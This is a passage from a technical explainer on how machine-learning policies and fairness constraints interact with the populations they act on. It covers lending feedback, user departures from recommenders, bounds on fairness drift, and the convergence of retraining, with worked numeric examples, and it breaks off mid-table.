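The model also assumes that people copy only members of their own group, which Raab and Liu consider their most tenuous assumption. Raab notes that race or sex may not divide people in this way, and proposes defining the model's groups as sets of people who don't exchange information about strategies with people in other groups.

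The conclusion is sensitive to the assumption that people copy only within their own group. With the original payoffs, starting rates of 50% and 30%, and demographic parity, both groups would be 38% qualified after one round if people copied from the whole population without regard to group. Even if only a quarter of the people they compared themselves with came from the other group, the gap would narrow to 17 points in that round, whereas it widens to 36 in closed groups. Segregated neighbourhoods and schools may come close to closed groups, but people in a mixed workplace can see what has worked for the other group.

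When people become qualified only by imitation, a group with no qualified members stays that way because there is nobody to copy, however much its members would benefit from qualifying. Real groups usually have a few members who become qualified for reasons of their own, and other models include them.

### What a loan does to the borrower

People in Raab and Liu's model respond to what they see happen to others, but a loan can also change the person who receives it. Borrowers who repay end up with better credit scores, and those who default end up with worse ones. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Lydia Liu et al., 2018) studied this effect over a single round. According to *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024), the 2018 paper found that a lender required to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity (equal approval rates for qualified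 people) can leave a group's scores lower than an unconstrained lender would.

The lending example from the previous section shows why. It had twenty applicants at each of the scores 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85, and 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of them, respectively, would repay. Suppose that repaying raises a score by 5 points and defaulting lowers it by 10. A loan then helps the average borrower only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

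| Lowest score approved | Average change in the group's scores |
|---|---|
| 85 | +0.7 |
| 75 | +1.1 |
| 65 | +0.9 |
| 55 | +0.1 |
| 45 | −1.3 |

If a fairness rule leads the lender to relax its threshold from 85 to 75, the group gains. If the rule pushes the threshold from 65 down to 55, most of the group's gain disappears, and at 45 the loans do more harm than good. The effect depends on where the threshold stood before the rule and on how much damage a default does. If a default took away only 5 points, loans to people at 65 would help them on average. Zhang and Hosoi argue for changing that penalty directly. They prove that in their model, under broad conditions, the advantaged group gains at least as much as the disadvantaged one with any single threshold for everyone, so no such threshold closes the gap in that round.

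These results don't show that fairness rules are harmful in general. Zhang and Hosoi also describe a study by Williams and Kolter that reached the opposite conclusion after only slightly changing how scores respond to loans. In that study, a lender with no fairness constraint could increase inequality, while a constrained lender could sometimes narrow the gap between the groups.

Zhang and colleagues trace such disagreements to how a decision affects the person who receives it. For each group, their model has four probabilities of being qualified in the next round, one for each combination of current status (qualified or unqualified) and lending decision (approved or refused). If approval raises the chance for both qualified and unqualified people, for instance because a loan pays for training, they call it a "leg-up" effect. If approval lowers the chance for both, because people who have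 got what they wanted stop trying, they call it "lack of motivation".

One round of the original example shows the difference, with 50% and 30% qualified and the same thresholds as before. In the leg-up case, an unqualified person who is refused has a 20% chance of being qualified next time, and a qualified person who is refused has a 60% chance. Approval raises these chances to 40% and 80%. In the lack-of-motivation case, the chances are 40% and 80% after refusal, and approval lowers them to 20% and 60%.

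| Effect of approval | Next rates with no constraint, A and B | Next rates under demographic parity, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 0.51, 0.38 | 0.48, 0.40 |
| Lack of motivation | 0.49, 0.46 | 0.52, 0.44 |

In the first case parity leaves a smaller gap than no constraint does (8 points compared with 13), and in the second it leaves a larger one (8 compared with 3). The lender, the rule and the starting population are the same in both cases.

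In this example the two groups respond identically to decisions. Zhang and colleagues prove that if such groups also have the same score curves, and the system can settle at only one pair of rates, the groups end up equal with or without a fairness rule. The rule changes only how they get there. Lasting effects appear when the groups differ. If one group finds it harder to become or stay qualified, both demographic parity and equal opportunity shrink the long-run gap under a leg-up effect, or at least don't widen it. Under lack of motivation, neither can shrink it. If the groups respond alike but the score understates one of them, even a leg-up effect doesn't guarantee that both rules will narrow the gap. In the case Zhang and colleagues analyse, equal opportunity always narrows it, while demographic parity may narrow it or reverse it.

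A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, pointed out that its model leaves out people who react to how a policy affects their whole group. Raab and Liu's result comes from this kind of reaction, so the two models describe different mechanisms, and both could operate at once. A loan might help its recipient get ahead while leading the neighbours to conclude that qualifications don't matter.

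### Two ways to equalise approvals

A lender can equalize approval rates by refusing qualified applicants from the advantaged group or by approving unqualified ones from the disadvantaged group. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, show that the choice depends on the sizes of the groups and on how much approving a qualified or an unqualified applicant is worth to the lender. For simplicity, they assume that the lender can tell exactly who is qualified.

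Suppose again that two groups are the same size, with 50% of A and 30% of B qualified, and that a good loan earns the lender 1. If a bad loan costs 2, the lender makes no bad loans. It approves every qualified person in B but only 60% of the qualified people in A, so that 30% of each group gets a loan. If a bad loan costs 0.5, the lender approves every qualified person in both groups and 29% of the unqualified people in B, so that 50% of each group gets a loan.

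The long-run effects partly support each side of the dispute. Mouzannar and colleagues assume that both groups respond alike to approval rates, and that qualified people are at least as likely as unqualified people to be qualified next time. Under those assumptions, refusing good applicants from the advantaged group reliably makes the two groups equally qualified, but possibly at a lower level than either would otherwise have reached. Approving unqualified applicants doesn't always make the groups equal, and can even prevent equality between groups that would have reached it on their own. When it does lead to equality, though, the population ends up at least as qualified as it would have been without the rule, and sometimes more.

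Mouzannar and colleagues also separate cases by what would happen with no rule. If the groups would converge anyway, a parity rule does little in the long run except speed up convergence. That can still be worthwhile, since they show that a parity rule may raise the institution's own total payoff if equality would otherwise arrive slowly. If the groups would settle at different levels, which Mouzannar and colleagues think is more realistic, a rule may raise the lower group from a level where it would otherwise stay. Raab's simulations are the first kind of case, and the example with B at 15% is the second.

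### How common is the bad outcome?

Proving that harm is possible doesn't show how often a regulator should expect it. In *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications*, Montaseri and Gohari (2024) drew the population's responses at random. In their model, the regulator fines an institution in proportion to the difference between its selection rates for two groups. They took the starting population from records of 20,649 American law students, counted grade averages of 3.0 and above as qualified, and generated 20 random sets of probabilities for how people's grades would change after selection or rejection. Both groups had the same probabilities in each run, so without a fine the difference in selection rates would have vanished in time. With a moderate fine, the difference ended above its starting level in 7 of the 20 runs.

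That rate is weak evidence about real institutions, since nothing suggests that people's responses are distributed like random draws. In another experiment, Montaseri and Gohari drew 100 sets of probabilities in which selection made people at least as likely to move up a level and no more likely to move down. The groups converged in all 100. They also prove that, under the same condition, if people move at most one level at a time, the system can only come to rest with the two groups equal, whatever the fine. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' leg-up result, although the two models treat fairness rules differently.

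A second safeguard is mobility, because a gap cannot build up if people often change level for reasons unrelated to selection. With two levels, this holds if every possible change, including staying put, has a probability above one quarter. If each has a probability of at least 30%, for example, the gap shrinks by at least a fifth every round under any fine. In the replicator model, at the opposite extreme, a group with no qualified members can never acquire any.

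A fine that only partly enforces equal selection can be worse than one that fully enforces it or no fine at all. In one of Montaseri and Gohari's examples, a small fine changes nothing and the groups become equal on their own, while a large one forces equal selection from the start and keeps it there. A fine between the two changes whom the institution selects but is too small to equalise selection rates, and the difference in rates grows over time. In the law school data, even a fine that produced equal selection on the first day sometimes failed to maintain it as the population changed.

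Zhang and colleagues ran similar simulations on American credit scores. Under leg-up effects, demographic parity generally brought the repayment rates of Black and white borrowers closer together than equal opportunity did. They also used records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 29% of the settings where the counterpart of lack of motivation held, the reoffending rate kept swinging up and down, so there was no long-run outcome to compare.

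All of these experiments start from real data but assume how people will respond, because each dataset records a population only once. The data therefore don't show how a loan changes the borrower's chance of repaying the next one, or how it changes the neighbours' view of whether repaying is worthwhile. These two effects determine whether a lending policy helps or harms. Zhang and colleagues point to research on group lending, in which training and good leadership among borrowers improved repayment. A leg-up effect is a reasonable assumption if a lender provides that kind of support along with the loan, but it is much harder to justify if the lender only lowers its threshold.

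## When badly served people leave

People who get little from a policy can stop using it. For example, if a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with some accents than with others, people with those accents give up on it sooner, and the company collects fewer recordings of them. When engineers train the next version to make as few mistakes as possible on average, those accents count for less, and the new version may understand them even worse. Only each group's share of the users has changed, not how anyone speaks or what they want.

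### A service with two audiences

Raab models this with a firm that recommends videos to two groups of people with different tastes. Each group has an average loss ℓ, which measures how badly the recommendations suit it. The share of the group that uses the service, ρ, depends on that loss through a function φ, so ρ = φ(ℓ). The firm's total loss adds up the groups, each weighted by its participation:

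L = ℓ₁ρ₁ + ℓ₂ρ₂

A loss of 0 means a service that practically nobody would use, and −1 is the best that either group can get. In Raab's example, participation follows

φ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + exp[20(ℓ + 0.62)])

Only 8% of a group takes part at a loss of −0.5, compared with half at −0.62 and 97% at −0.8.

The firm's best possible pairs of losses lie on a quarter circle, ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² = 1, so a perfect service for one group is useless to the other. If the firm serves both groups equally well, each has a loss of −0.71 and 85% of each group takes part. The average loss per potential user is then −0.602, the lowest the firm can achieve once people have responded.

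When the firm retrains, it treats current participation as fixed and picks the point on the quarter circle with the lowest total loss. That point serves the groups in proportion to their participation. If group A has twice as many users as group B, A's loss will be twice as far below zero as B's.

Suppose the first policy is slightly off, five degrees along the circle from equal service, in A's favour. Raab's formulas then give the following.

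| Policy | Loss for A and B | Average loss on the users it was trained for | Participation of A and B after they respond | Average loss after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −0.77, −0.64 | – | 95%, 61% | −0.560 |
| First retraining | −0.84, −0.54 | −0.565 | 99%, 17% | −0.462 |
| Second retraining | −0.98, −0.17 | −0.502 | 100%, 0.01% | −0.492 |
| Third retraining | −1.00, 0.00 | −0.500 | 100%, 0% | −0.500 |

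Each retraining improves the service for the people using it at the time. The first lowers their average loss from −0.560 to −0.565, the second from −0.462 to −0.502, and the third from −0.492 to −0.500. Yet the firm ends up with one audience instead of two and a worse result than it started with. Throughout, it had the right objective, which was to serve as many people as possible, as well as possible. It gave both groups equal importance, and no fairness rule constrained it.

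The firm might not notice, either. Only the first retraining makes the final column worse. A manager who started keeping records after that would see the average loss improve with each new version, and couldn't tell from those records that −0.602 had ever been possible.

### Why the best point doesn't hold

If the firm started at exactly equal service, both groups would participate equally and retraining would change nothing. But a real firm will always be slightly off, because it estimates losses from a finite sample. Near that point, each retraining multiplies any deviation by about 2.1, so a deviation of one degree grows to more than four degrees after two retrainings.

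This happens because the firm's retraining counts an improvement only for the people already there. Under the starting policy in the table, a small improvement counts 0.95 per unit for group A and 0.61 for group B, so the firm shifts its effort towards A. But an improvement also brings people back, and B has far more people to bring back. Including them raises the value to 1.7 for A and 3.7 for B. The firm moves in the wrong direction because it leaves out the larger part of the benefit. *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies* (Raab, Boczar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a training method, constrained projected gradient, that includes it. The paper measures unfairness by the variance of participation rates, which in the table rises from 0.03 to 0.17 and then to 0.25, the highest value possible with two groups.

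The damage from retraining depends on how close people are to leaving. Suppose people were easier to satisfy, and half of each group would take part at a loss of −0.5 instead of −0.62. At equal service, 98% of each group would participate, and small differences in quality would drive few people away. The same five-degree error would shrink to about one and a half degrees after one retraining and then almost vanish. A policy would still lose the neglected group only if it started more than about 13 degrees off. Ordinary retraining can therefore be safe when both groups find the service comfortably good, but it can be dangerous when many people are only just willing to use it.

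### Disparity amplification

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) is an influential early analysis of this feedback. It uses *representation disparity* to mean that a model is accurate on average but poor for a minority, and *disparity amplification* to mean that this gap grows as the minority leaves. It assumes that a group's users in the next round are the current users who stay plus a fixed number of newcomers, and that the share who stay falls as the group's loss rises.

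In a simple example, a small imbalance between two groups grows as users leave. Half the users want the answer 1, half want −1, and the model must give everyone the same number. A user's loss is the squared distance from what they want, and a user with loss x stays with probability e^−x. The fair answer is 0. If the first group has 51% of the users instead, the model's answer, which is the average of what users want, moves to 0.02. That group's loss falls from 1 to 0.96, and the other's rises to 1.04. After departures and new arrivals, the first group has 51.1%. The imbalance grows by about a tenth each round. Besides 0, the only answers that would stay the same from round to round are 1 and −1, which each give one group exactly what it wants.

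With absolute distance instead of squared distance, the best single answer jumps to 1 as soon as the first group has any majority. Hashimoto and colleagues show that in this case no retention function can make the fair answer stable.

They also simulated a classifier that began with similar, high accuracy on two groups of equal size, so an audit at the start would have found nothing wrong. In most runs, chance variation in who stayed was enough to make one group's accuracy fall rapidly after about 300 rounds.

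A larger majority makes such a slide more likely. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender that keeps learning whether each visitor belongs to the popular or the niche audience. People visit more often after a correct guess and less often after a wrong one. The recommender can keep both audiences if they look different enough in the data. If they look too similar, the niche audience starts to leave once the popular audience exceeds a critical share of the population. In one of the paper's examples this share is 35%, so the niche audience starts to leave even when it makes up half the population.

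The critical share also changes as people come and go. In another example, it starts at 53%, above the popular audience's 50% share, so both audiences' visits grow at first. But that growth lowers the critical share to 49%, and the niche audience then leaves for good. Early results can therefore be misleading even when the firm measures the right thing.

### Training for the worst-served group

Hashimoto and colleagues propose using *distributionally robust optimisation* instead of minimising the ordinary average loss. This method minimises the highest average loss that could result from giving some users more weight and others less, within a set limit. In practice, users whose loss is below a threshold add nothing to the training objective, and every other user adds the square of their loss above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a user with a loss of 0.9 adds 0.16 and a user with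 a loss of 0.6 adds 0.01. The developer needs to assume a minimum size for the smallest group, but doesn't have to know which groups exist or who belongs to them. This is useful in applications like speech recognition, where companies rarely have that information.

In the simulated classifier, this kept accuracy at about 80% for both groups. In Raab's example, training for the worse-served group would lead directly to equal service from any starting point, because the group's current size no longer affects its weight.

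But that success depends on both groups being equally easy to serve. Suppose the best possible loss for B were −0.5 instead of −1. Training for the worse-served group would then give both groups a loss of −0.45, and only 3% of each would take part. A firm that served A alone would keep nearly all of A. Trying to protect the worst-off group can therefore drive away almost everyone, including that group.

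Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on people with a text autocomplete system. They trained ten versions on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, using ordinary and robust training on each of five mixtures of the two dialects. A thousand workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with the system's help. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. For the African-American English tweets, median satisfaction was 4.0 with robust training and 3.7 with ordinary training. The share of people willing to keep using the system was 85% with robust training and 70% with ordinary training. For the Standard American English tweets, both figures were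 slightly lower with robust training.

This is decent evidence that the training method changes how people feel about a service, but weaker evidence about whether they leave. The workers were typing assigned tweets, which were not necessarily in their own dialect, and answering a survey is easier than giving up a tool. The long-run figures come from the simulation. The comments suggest an unexpected reason for the gain. People seemed to value help with slang more than help with common words, and the training loss did not capture this.

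Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it treats as a minority may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination. The method also has trouble with sabotage, because someone who feeds the system strange data creates a cluster of high-loss cases that looks much like a neglected minority.

### When there is somewhere else to go

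The models so far have one service, and people who leave it drop out of the model. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) lets people move between several services, each of which retrains on its current users. The paper proves that, in a broad class of models, an outcome persists after small disturbances only if each group uses a single service. Under mild assumptions, the outcome with the best total accuracy is one of these persistent outcomes.

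In Raab's example, a second firm that specialised in group B would lower the average loss to −1.00, compared with the −0.602 that one firm could achieve by serving both groups equally. With two firms, the feedback that ruins a single service helps match each group with a firm that serves it well. Dean and colleagues suggest that language models could specialise in the same way if people took creative tasks to one model and homework questions to another.

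This is a good reason not to treat every departure as a failure. But it applies only if another service is willing and able to serve the people who left. A small group may still have to share a service built mainly for others. And people have no competitor to turn to when the only lender in town keeps misjudging them, or when they must deal with a public agency.

### Do people really leave?

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) provides the best recent evidence, from an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. For 2 million users chosen at random, the platform replaced the personalised feed with randomly selected posts. Over a month, their time on the platform fell by 35%, and the number of posts they viewed fell by 14%, from 247 to 212.

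The loss was uneven. In Kalra's study, the people who had viewed the most "toxic" posts, mainly abuse of India's Muslim minority, cut their viewing by 23%. They were also more likely to leave altogether, and in a survey they reported spending more time on other platforms. So changing a recommender can alter who stays, as the participation models assume. In this case, though, many people would be glad to see the badly served group leave, and its members took their tastes to other platforms.

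The experiment shows that worse service causes people to leave. It doesn't test whether a retrained model then serves them even worse, since the random feed did not learn from anyone. The evidence for that second step is observational. Shashidhar and colleagues analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform and counted people as having left after 30 consecutive days of inactivity. Nearly half of those who listened mostly to niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who listened mostly to popular music. Their model, fitted to this data, predicted that the niche audience would drop out. However, people with niche tastes may differ in other ways that make them more likely to leave, so the recommender may not account for the whole gap.

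It is harder to show that a platform can bring such people back. On Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job-matching platform, candidates with few recent matches were much more likely to leave. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, tested a remedy there for four weeks in late 2025. For about half of some 6,000 recruiters, the platform moved candidates up the rankings if they had received fewer than three recent messages from recruiters and were still a plausible match. The odds of leaving were 4% lower among candidates shown to these recruiters, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Many candidates appeared in both halves of the experiment, which would tend to hide a real effect. Ute and colleagues found no sign that companies were more likely to leave.

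Some people stay even when others treat them badly. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) examined an online platform where minority drivers faced discrimination. The researchers returned to the drivers' profiles in December 2018 and counted those with no new reviews as having left. Minority drivers were less likely to have left than other drivers, though among new drivers there was no evidence of a difference. Minority drivers may have stayed because they had few better ways to earn the money, or because they expected good reviews to improve their treatment. A model in which participation depends only on the quality of treatment would have wrongly predicted that they were more likely to leave.

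### Creators

Recommenders can also lose the people who make what they recommend, and better predictions may not prevent this. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that a ranking concentrates attention at the top, so tiny differences in score can produce large differences in audience even if every score is correct.

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports a field experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks, Twitter showed some users' posts more often, and the researchers followed those users for another two weeks. Each extra like, reply or retweet led the average user to spend only 8.4 more seconds on the platform. Most people barely changed their behaviour, but the most responsive 1% each spent over two minutes more, and some users also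 posted more. These results suggest that a single participation curve would describe creators poorly, although the experiment tested gaining an audience, and losing one may affect people differently.

Mummalaneni and colleagues recommend that platforms direct extra attention to the creators who respond to it most. They also note that boosting everyone equally would leave the ranking unchanged, so giving some creators more attention means giving others less. A platform that followed this advice would need to check whether any of the creators it moved down the ranking would quit.

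## Whether retraining restores alignment

Raab's lender resets its thresholds after every round, so it always meets its constraint when it sets them. A real lender might keep the same thresholds for a year while applicants respond to them. The harm depends on how far the policy can drift from the constraint before the next retraining, and on whether retraining repairs the damage.

### How far fairness can slip in the meantime

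Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive an upper limit on the slippage without assuming anything about why people change. For demographic parity, the derivation is short. Let s be a group's qualification rate, and let TPR and FPR be its true and false positive rates. The group's acceptance rate is

s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR = FPR + s × (TPR − FPR)

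Suppose that s changes, but qualified people still look the way qualified people did before, and unqualified people do too. As long as the policy stays the same, so do TPR and FPR. A change of Δs in the qualification rate then moves the acceptance rate by Δs × (TPR − FPR). The worst case for two groups is that their acceptance rates move in opposite directions, so

new gap ≤ old gap + |Δs in A| × |TPR − FPR in A| + |Δs in B| × |TPR − FPR in B|

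In the lending model's demographic parity round, the lender approved about 42% of each group, and people then copied whatever had worked.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified members approved (TPR) | 74% | 89% |
| Unqualified members approved (FPR) | 9% | 21% |
| Change in qualification rate | +10.1 points | −5.7 points |
| Resulting change in approval rate | +6.6 points | −3.8 points |
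| New approval rate under the old thresholds | 48% | 38% |

Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, the gap grows from zero to about 10 points, exactly the formula's upper limit. On Raab's measure the violation is 0.0027, well above the limit of 0.001 used earlier. If both qualification rates had fallen by 10 points, the formula's upper limit would have been 13 points, but the actual gap would have been 0.2 points.

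A lender can also use the formula to decide when to check its policy. A limit of 0.001 allows a gap of about 6 points. Because TPR − FPR is roughly 0.66 in both groups, the two qualification rates can move by a combined 9.5 points before the policy could exceed the limit. In this example they moved by 15.8 points in a single round.

This problem affects demographic parity but not equalized odds, and it is worse for more accurate policies. A lottery accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so its acceptance rates don't change when more people become qualified. A perfect policy accepts all qualified people and nobody else, so its acceptance rates change by as much as qualification rates do, and the same population change would open a gap of 15.8 points.

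Chen and colleagues also give a bound for changes in the features people show. If a policy accepts a share a of a group, and w is the new frequency of each feature value divided by its old frequency, the group's acceptance rate can change by at most √(a(1 − a) × variance of w). In the example of the lender with twenty applicants at each of five credit scores and a threshold of 60, suppose everyone at 55 climbs to 65. Then w is 0 at 55, 2 at 65 and 1 elsewhere, so its variance is 0.4. The bound is 31 percentage points, and the acceptance rate rises by 20.

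The researchers tested the bounds on about 1.6 million records from the US Census Bureau for 2014 to 2018. They trained classifiers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 from ten features, such as age and occupation, and compared the results for men and women. When they applied classifiers trained on 2014 data to the same states in 2018, the first bound overestimated the change in the gap but had the right order of magnitude. When they moved classifiers from one state to another, the second bound was useful only for some thresholds. Nobody in these data was responding to the classifiers, so the tests show that the bounds can work under ordinary social change. A bank must still estimate how far its own lending will move qualification rates before it can use the formula.

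Retraining closes the gap in the lending model, but only until people respond again. With 60% of A and 24% of B now qualified, the lender sets new thresholds and approves 46% of each group. After people respond to these thresholds, the lender approves 53% of A and 40% of B, a gap of 13 points instead of 10.

### Stability and optimality

Retraining can stop for good only at a policy that it would leave unchanged. A policy θ* is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the population that it causes:

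θ* minimises L(θ, D(θ*)) over θ

Here the population stays at D(θ*) while the developer compares policies. A policy is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each candidate meets its own population:

θ minimises L(θ, D(θ))

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced both definitions and used a biased-coin example to show that they can pick out different policies. The same arithmetic works for a lender. Suppose that without a model, 60% of the riskier half of its borrowers and 40% of the safer half would default. (These rates are unrealistically high to keep the numbers simple.) The model predicts a default rate of 50% plus some number of points for the riskier half, and 50% minus the same number for the safer half. The lender charges more interest where predicted risk is higher, so each point the model adds to its prediction raises the real default rate by 0.3 points,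 and each point it subtracts lowers the rate by 0.3 points.

The first model predicts a 60% default rate for the riskier half, and 63% of them default. The second predicts 63%, and 63.9% default. With repeated retraining, the prediction converges to 64.3%, where it matches the outcome. This stable policy has an average squared error of 0.230.

The optimal policy predicts that 75% of the riskier borrowers will default, and 67.5% do. Its predictions are wrong on average, but its squared error, 0.225, is lower than the stable policy's because exaggerating the difference between the two halves makes them easier to tell apart. It also drives more of the riskier borrowers into default than the stable policy does. A developer who cares about borrowers would therefore not want a policy merely because it is stable or optimal.

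### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable policy, from any starting point, if

εβ/γ < 1

The three symbols measure how strongly each part of the loop reacts. (This ε has nothing to do with the limit on V.)

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the population: how far it can move when the policy changes by one unit. The distance between two populations is the least average distance that one would have to move the data points to turn one population into the other.
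- β is the *smoothness* of the loss: how much its slope can change when the data or the policy changes by one unit.
- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss: how sharply it curves upwards around its lowest point.

If the policy changes by one unit, the population moves by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point then moves by at most εβ/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the stable policy by at most this factor. Ten retrainings reduce the distance a thousandfold if the factor is 0.5, but the same reduction can take 66 retrainings if it is 0.9.

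The video service in the previous section shows both outcomes, although its population depends on past policies as well as the present one. When it served its audiences almost equally, the factor was about 2.1, and the service drifted towards one audience. When users were easier to satisfy, the factor was well below 1, and small errors faded away.

Every part of the condition is needed. If the loss has no curvature, even a tiny response can flip the best policy from one extreme to the other at every retraining. If the population reacts abruptly, there may be no stable policy. Suppose a navigation service forecasts the chance of a traffic jam on a bypass. If the forecast is 50% or more, drivers avoid the bypass and it stays clear. If the forecast is below 50%, they all take it and it jams. Suppose also that the service starts with a forecast of 0% and retrains each day on the latest day's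 traffic. The bypass jams, so the next forecast is 100%. The bypass then stays clear, so the forecast returns to 0%, and the cycle repeats forever with a squared error of 1 every day. A constant forecast of 50% would have a squared error of 0.25, but retraining would always replace it.

Abrupt reactions are common because institutions often act on cutoffs. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite Wisconsin public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff, so a slight change in a prediction can have a large effect on the outcome.

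Perdomo and colleagues show that when the condition does hold, every stable policy lies within 2Kε/γ of every optimal one, where K is how fast the loss can change with the data. If people barely respond, ordinary retraining does almost as well as perfect foresight. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the theorem doesn't require the policy to predict well, so retraining can converge even with a crude model.

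Developers can also reuse data from earlier deployments when they retrain. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that this leads to a stable policy in a broader class of problems than using only the latest data. It can also reach a stable policy faster.

### Strong feedback and stable signals

Many real policies have a large influence on their data, so a theory limited to weak responses leaves out important cases. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a model in which the influence can be as strong as one likes. The average outcome for a case x is

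s(x) + k × h(x)

where h(x) is the deployed prediction, k is the strength of the feedback, and s(x) is the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. For a video platform, h might be a video's predicted watch time. The platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. The stable signal might reflect the quality of the video.

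Retraining to minimise squared error sets the next prediction equal to this average outcome. *Regularisation* adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the training loss, which pulls predictions towards zero. The update then becomes

next prediction = (s + k × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

Retraining converges if and only if the feedback strength k lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, where δ is the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, feedback stronger than 1 makes predictions grow without limit, but a large enough penalty always stops the growth.

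For example, suppose k is 1.5 and the stable signal is 3 minutes for video A and 1 minute for video B. The first model ranks the two videos in the wrong order.

| Retrainings | No penalty: A, B | Penalty δ = 3: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| 1 | 6, 7 | 1.50, 1.75 |
| 2 | 12, 11.5 | 1.31, 0.91 |
| 3 | 21, 18.3 | 1.24, 0.59 |
| Long run | Grows for ever | 1.20, 0.40 |

With the penalty, the predictions settle at the same 3 to 1 ratio as the stable signals, even though each extra minute of predicted watch time adds a minute and a half of real watch time. Hardt describes a platform where display ranking determines 90% of clicks and item quality 10%, and argues that repeated retraining would still eventually settle on quality.

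The predicted watch times are too low, though. The long-run predictions are 1.2 and 0.4 minutes, but at those predictions people watch for 4.8 and 1.6 minutes. This error doesn't matter to a platform that only ranks videos, because the order is still correct. It would matter to Raab's lender, which approves anyone with at least a 44% chance of being qualified. If its predictions were a quarter of the true chances, it would refuse almost everyone.

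A platform that needs only the ranking can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining instead of adding a penalty. Hardt proves that the predictions then converge to the direction of the stable signal, however strong the positive feedback is. With 90% feedback and 10% signal, the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal shrinks by at least a tenth with each retraining. Predictions that start at a right angle to the signal come within one degree of it after at most 46 retrainings.

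Even the ranking stays correct only if feedback is about equally strong for every case. Suppose video A has a stable signal of 3 and feedback of 0.5, while video B has a signal of 2 and feedback of 2.5. With the same penalty, the predictions settle at 0.86 for A and 1.33 for B, so the worse video ranks first. A policy that serves groups with different responses could make the same error.

The stable signal may also be something nobody wants to promote. A misleading thumbnail can attract viewers without a boost from the ranking, and retraining will pick up that appeal as readily as quality.

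Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train partly on text they generated themselves. If a tenth of each new training set is fresh human text and the latest model generates the rest, the model's distance from the distribution of human text shrinks by a tenth each round, so it halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all the old data and add fresh and generated text in the same proportions, each further halving takes about a thousand times as many rounds as there have been so far. These results assume unlimited data and perfect training, but they show that keeping old data can greatly slow a model's return to the human distribution.

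### Mixing past policies

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a single approximately stable policy is PPAD-complete. That is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the population responds linearly. They also prove that any method based on retraining needs exponentially many retrainings in the worst case.

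These are worst cases for policies with many parameters. A lender that adjusts a single threshold, and whose applicants respond smoothly, can find a stable threshold by repeatedly halving the search range. But the results rule out a general retraining method that quickly finds a single stable policy whenever people respond strongly. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn against adding more regularisation until retraining converges, because this may eliminate the desirable equilibria.

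Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the developer choose at random among several policies. A mixture is stable if no single policy would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They build one using *no-regret learning*, a family of methods whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. The developer runs such a method for T rounds, then picks one of the T resulting policies at random each time it needs a decision. Farina and Perdomo prove that, however people respond, this mixture is on average stable to within the total regret divided by T.

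The proof works because no-regret methods already handle an opponent who sees each policy and then picks the data that will hurt it most. A population that reacts to the policy can do no more harm than that opponent.

One such method is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. In the traffic example, the forecasts become 0%, 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and so on, approaching 50%. For this loss, the error in stability after T rounds is at most (ln T + 1)/T, which is 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. The mixture also approaches the optimal policy in this example, but that doesn't hold in general.

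With a mixture of policies, two identical applicants may get different decisions on the same day because the lender drew a different policy for each. This matters little for a traffic forecast, but many people would regard it as unfair in itself for loans. The theorem also requires the developer to deploy a long sequence of policies, including some bad early ones, before it has a mixture to use.

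### Why a stable policy may not be aligned

A stable policy looks best on the data it produced. The developer can't tell from this whether another policy would have produced a better population. In the models from earlier sections, retraining stops changing the policy at each of the following points.

| Policy | Where it comes to rest | Constraint in training | Effect on the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
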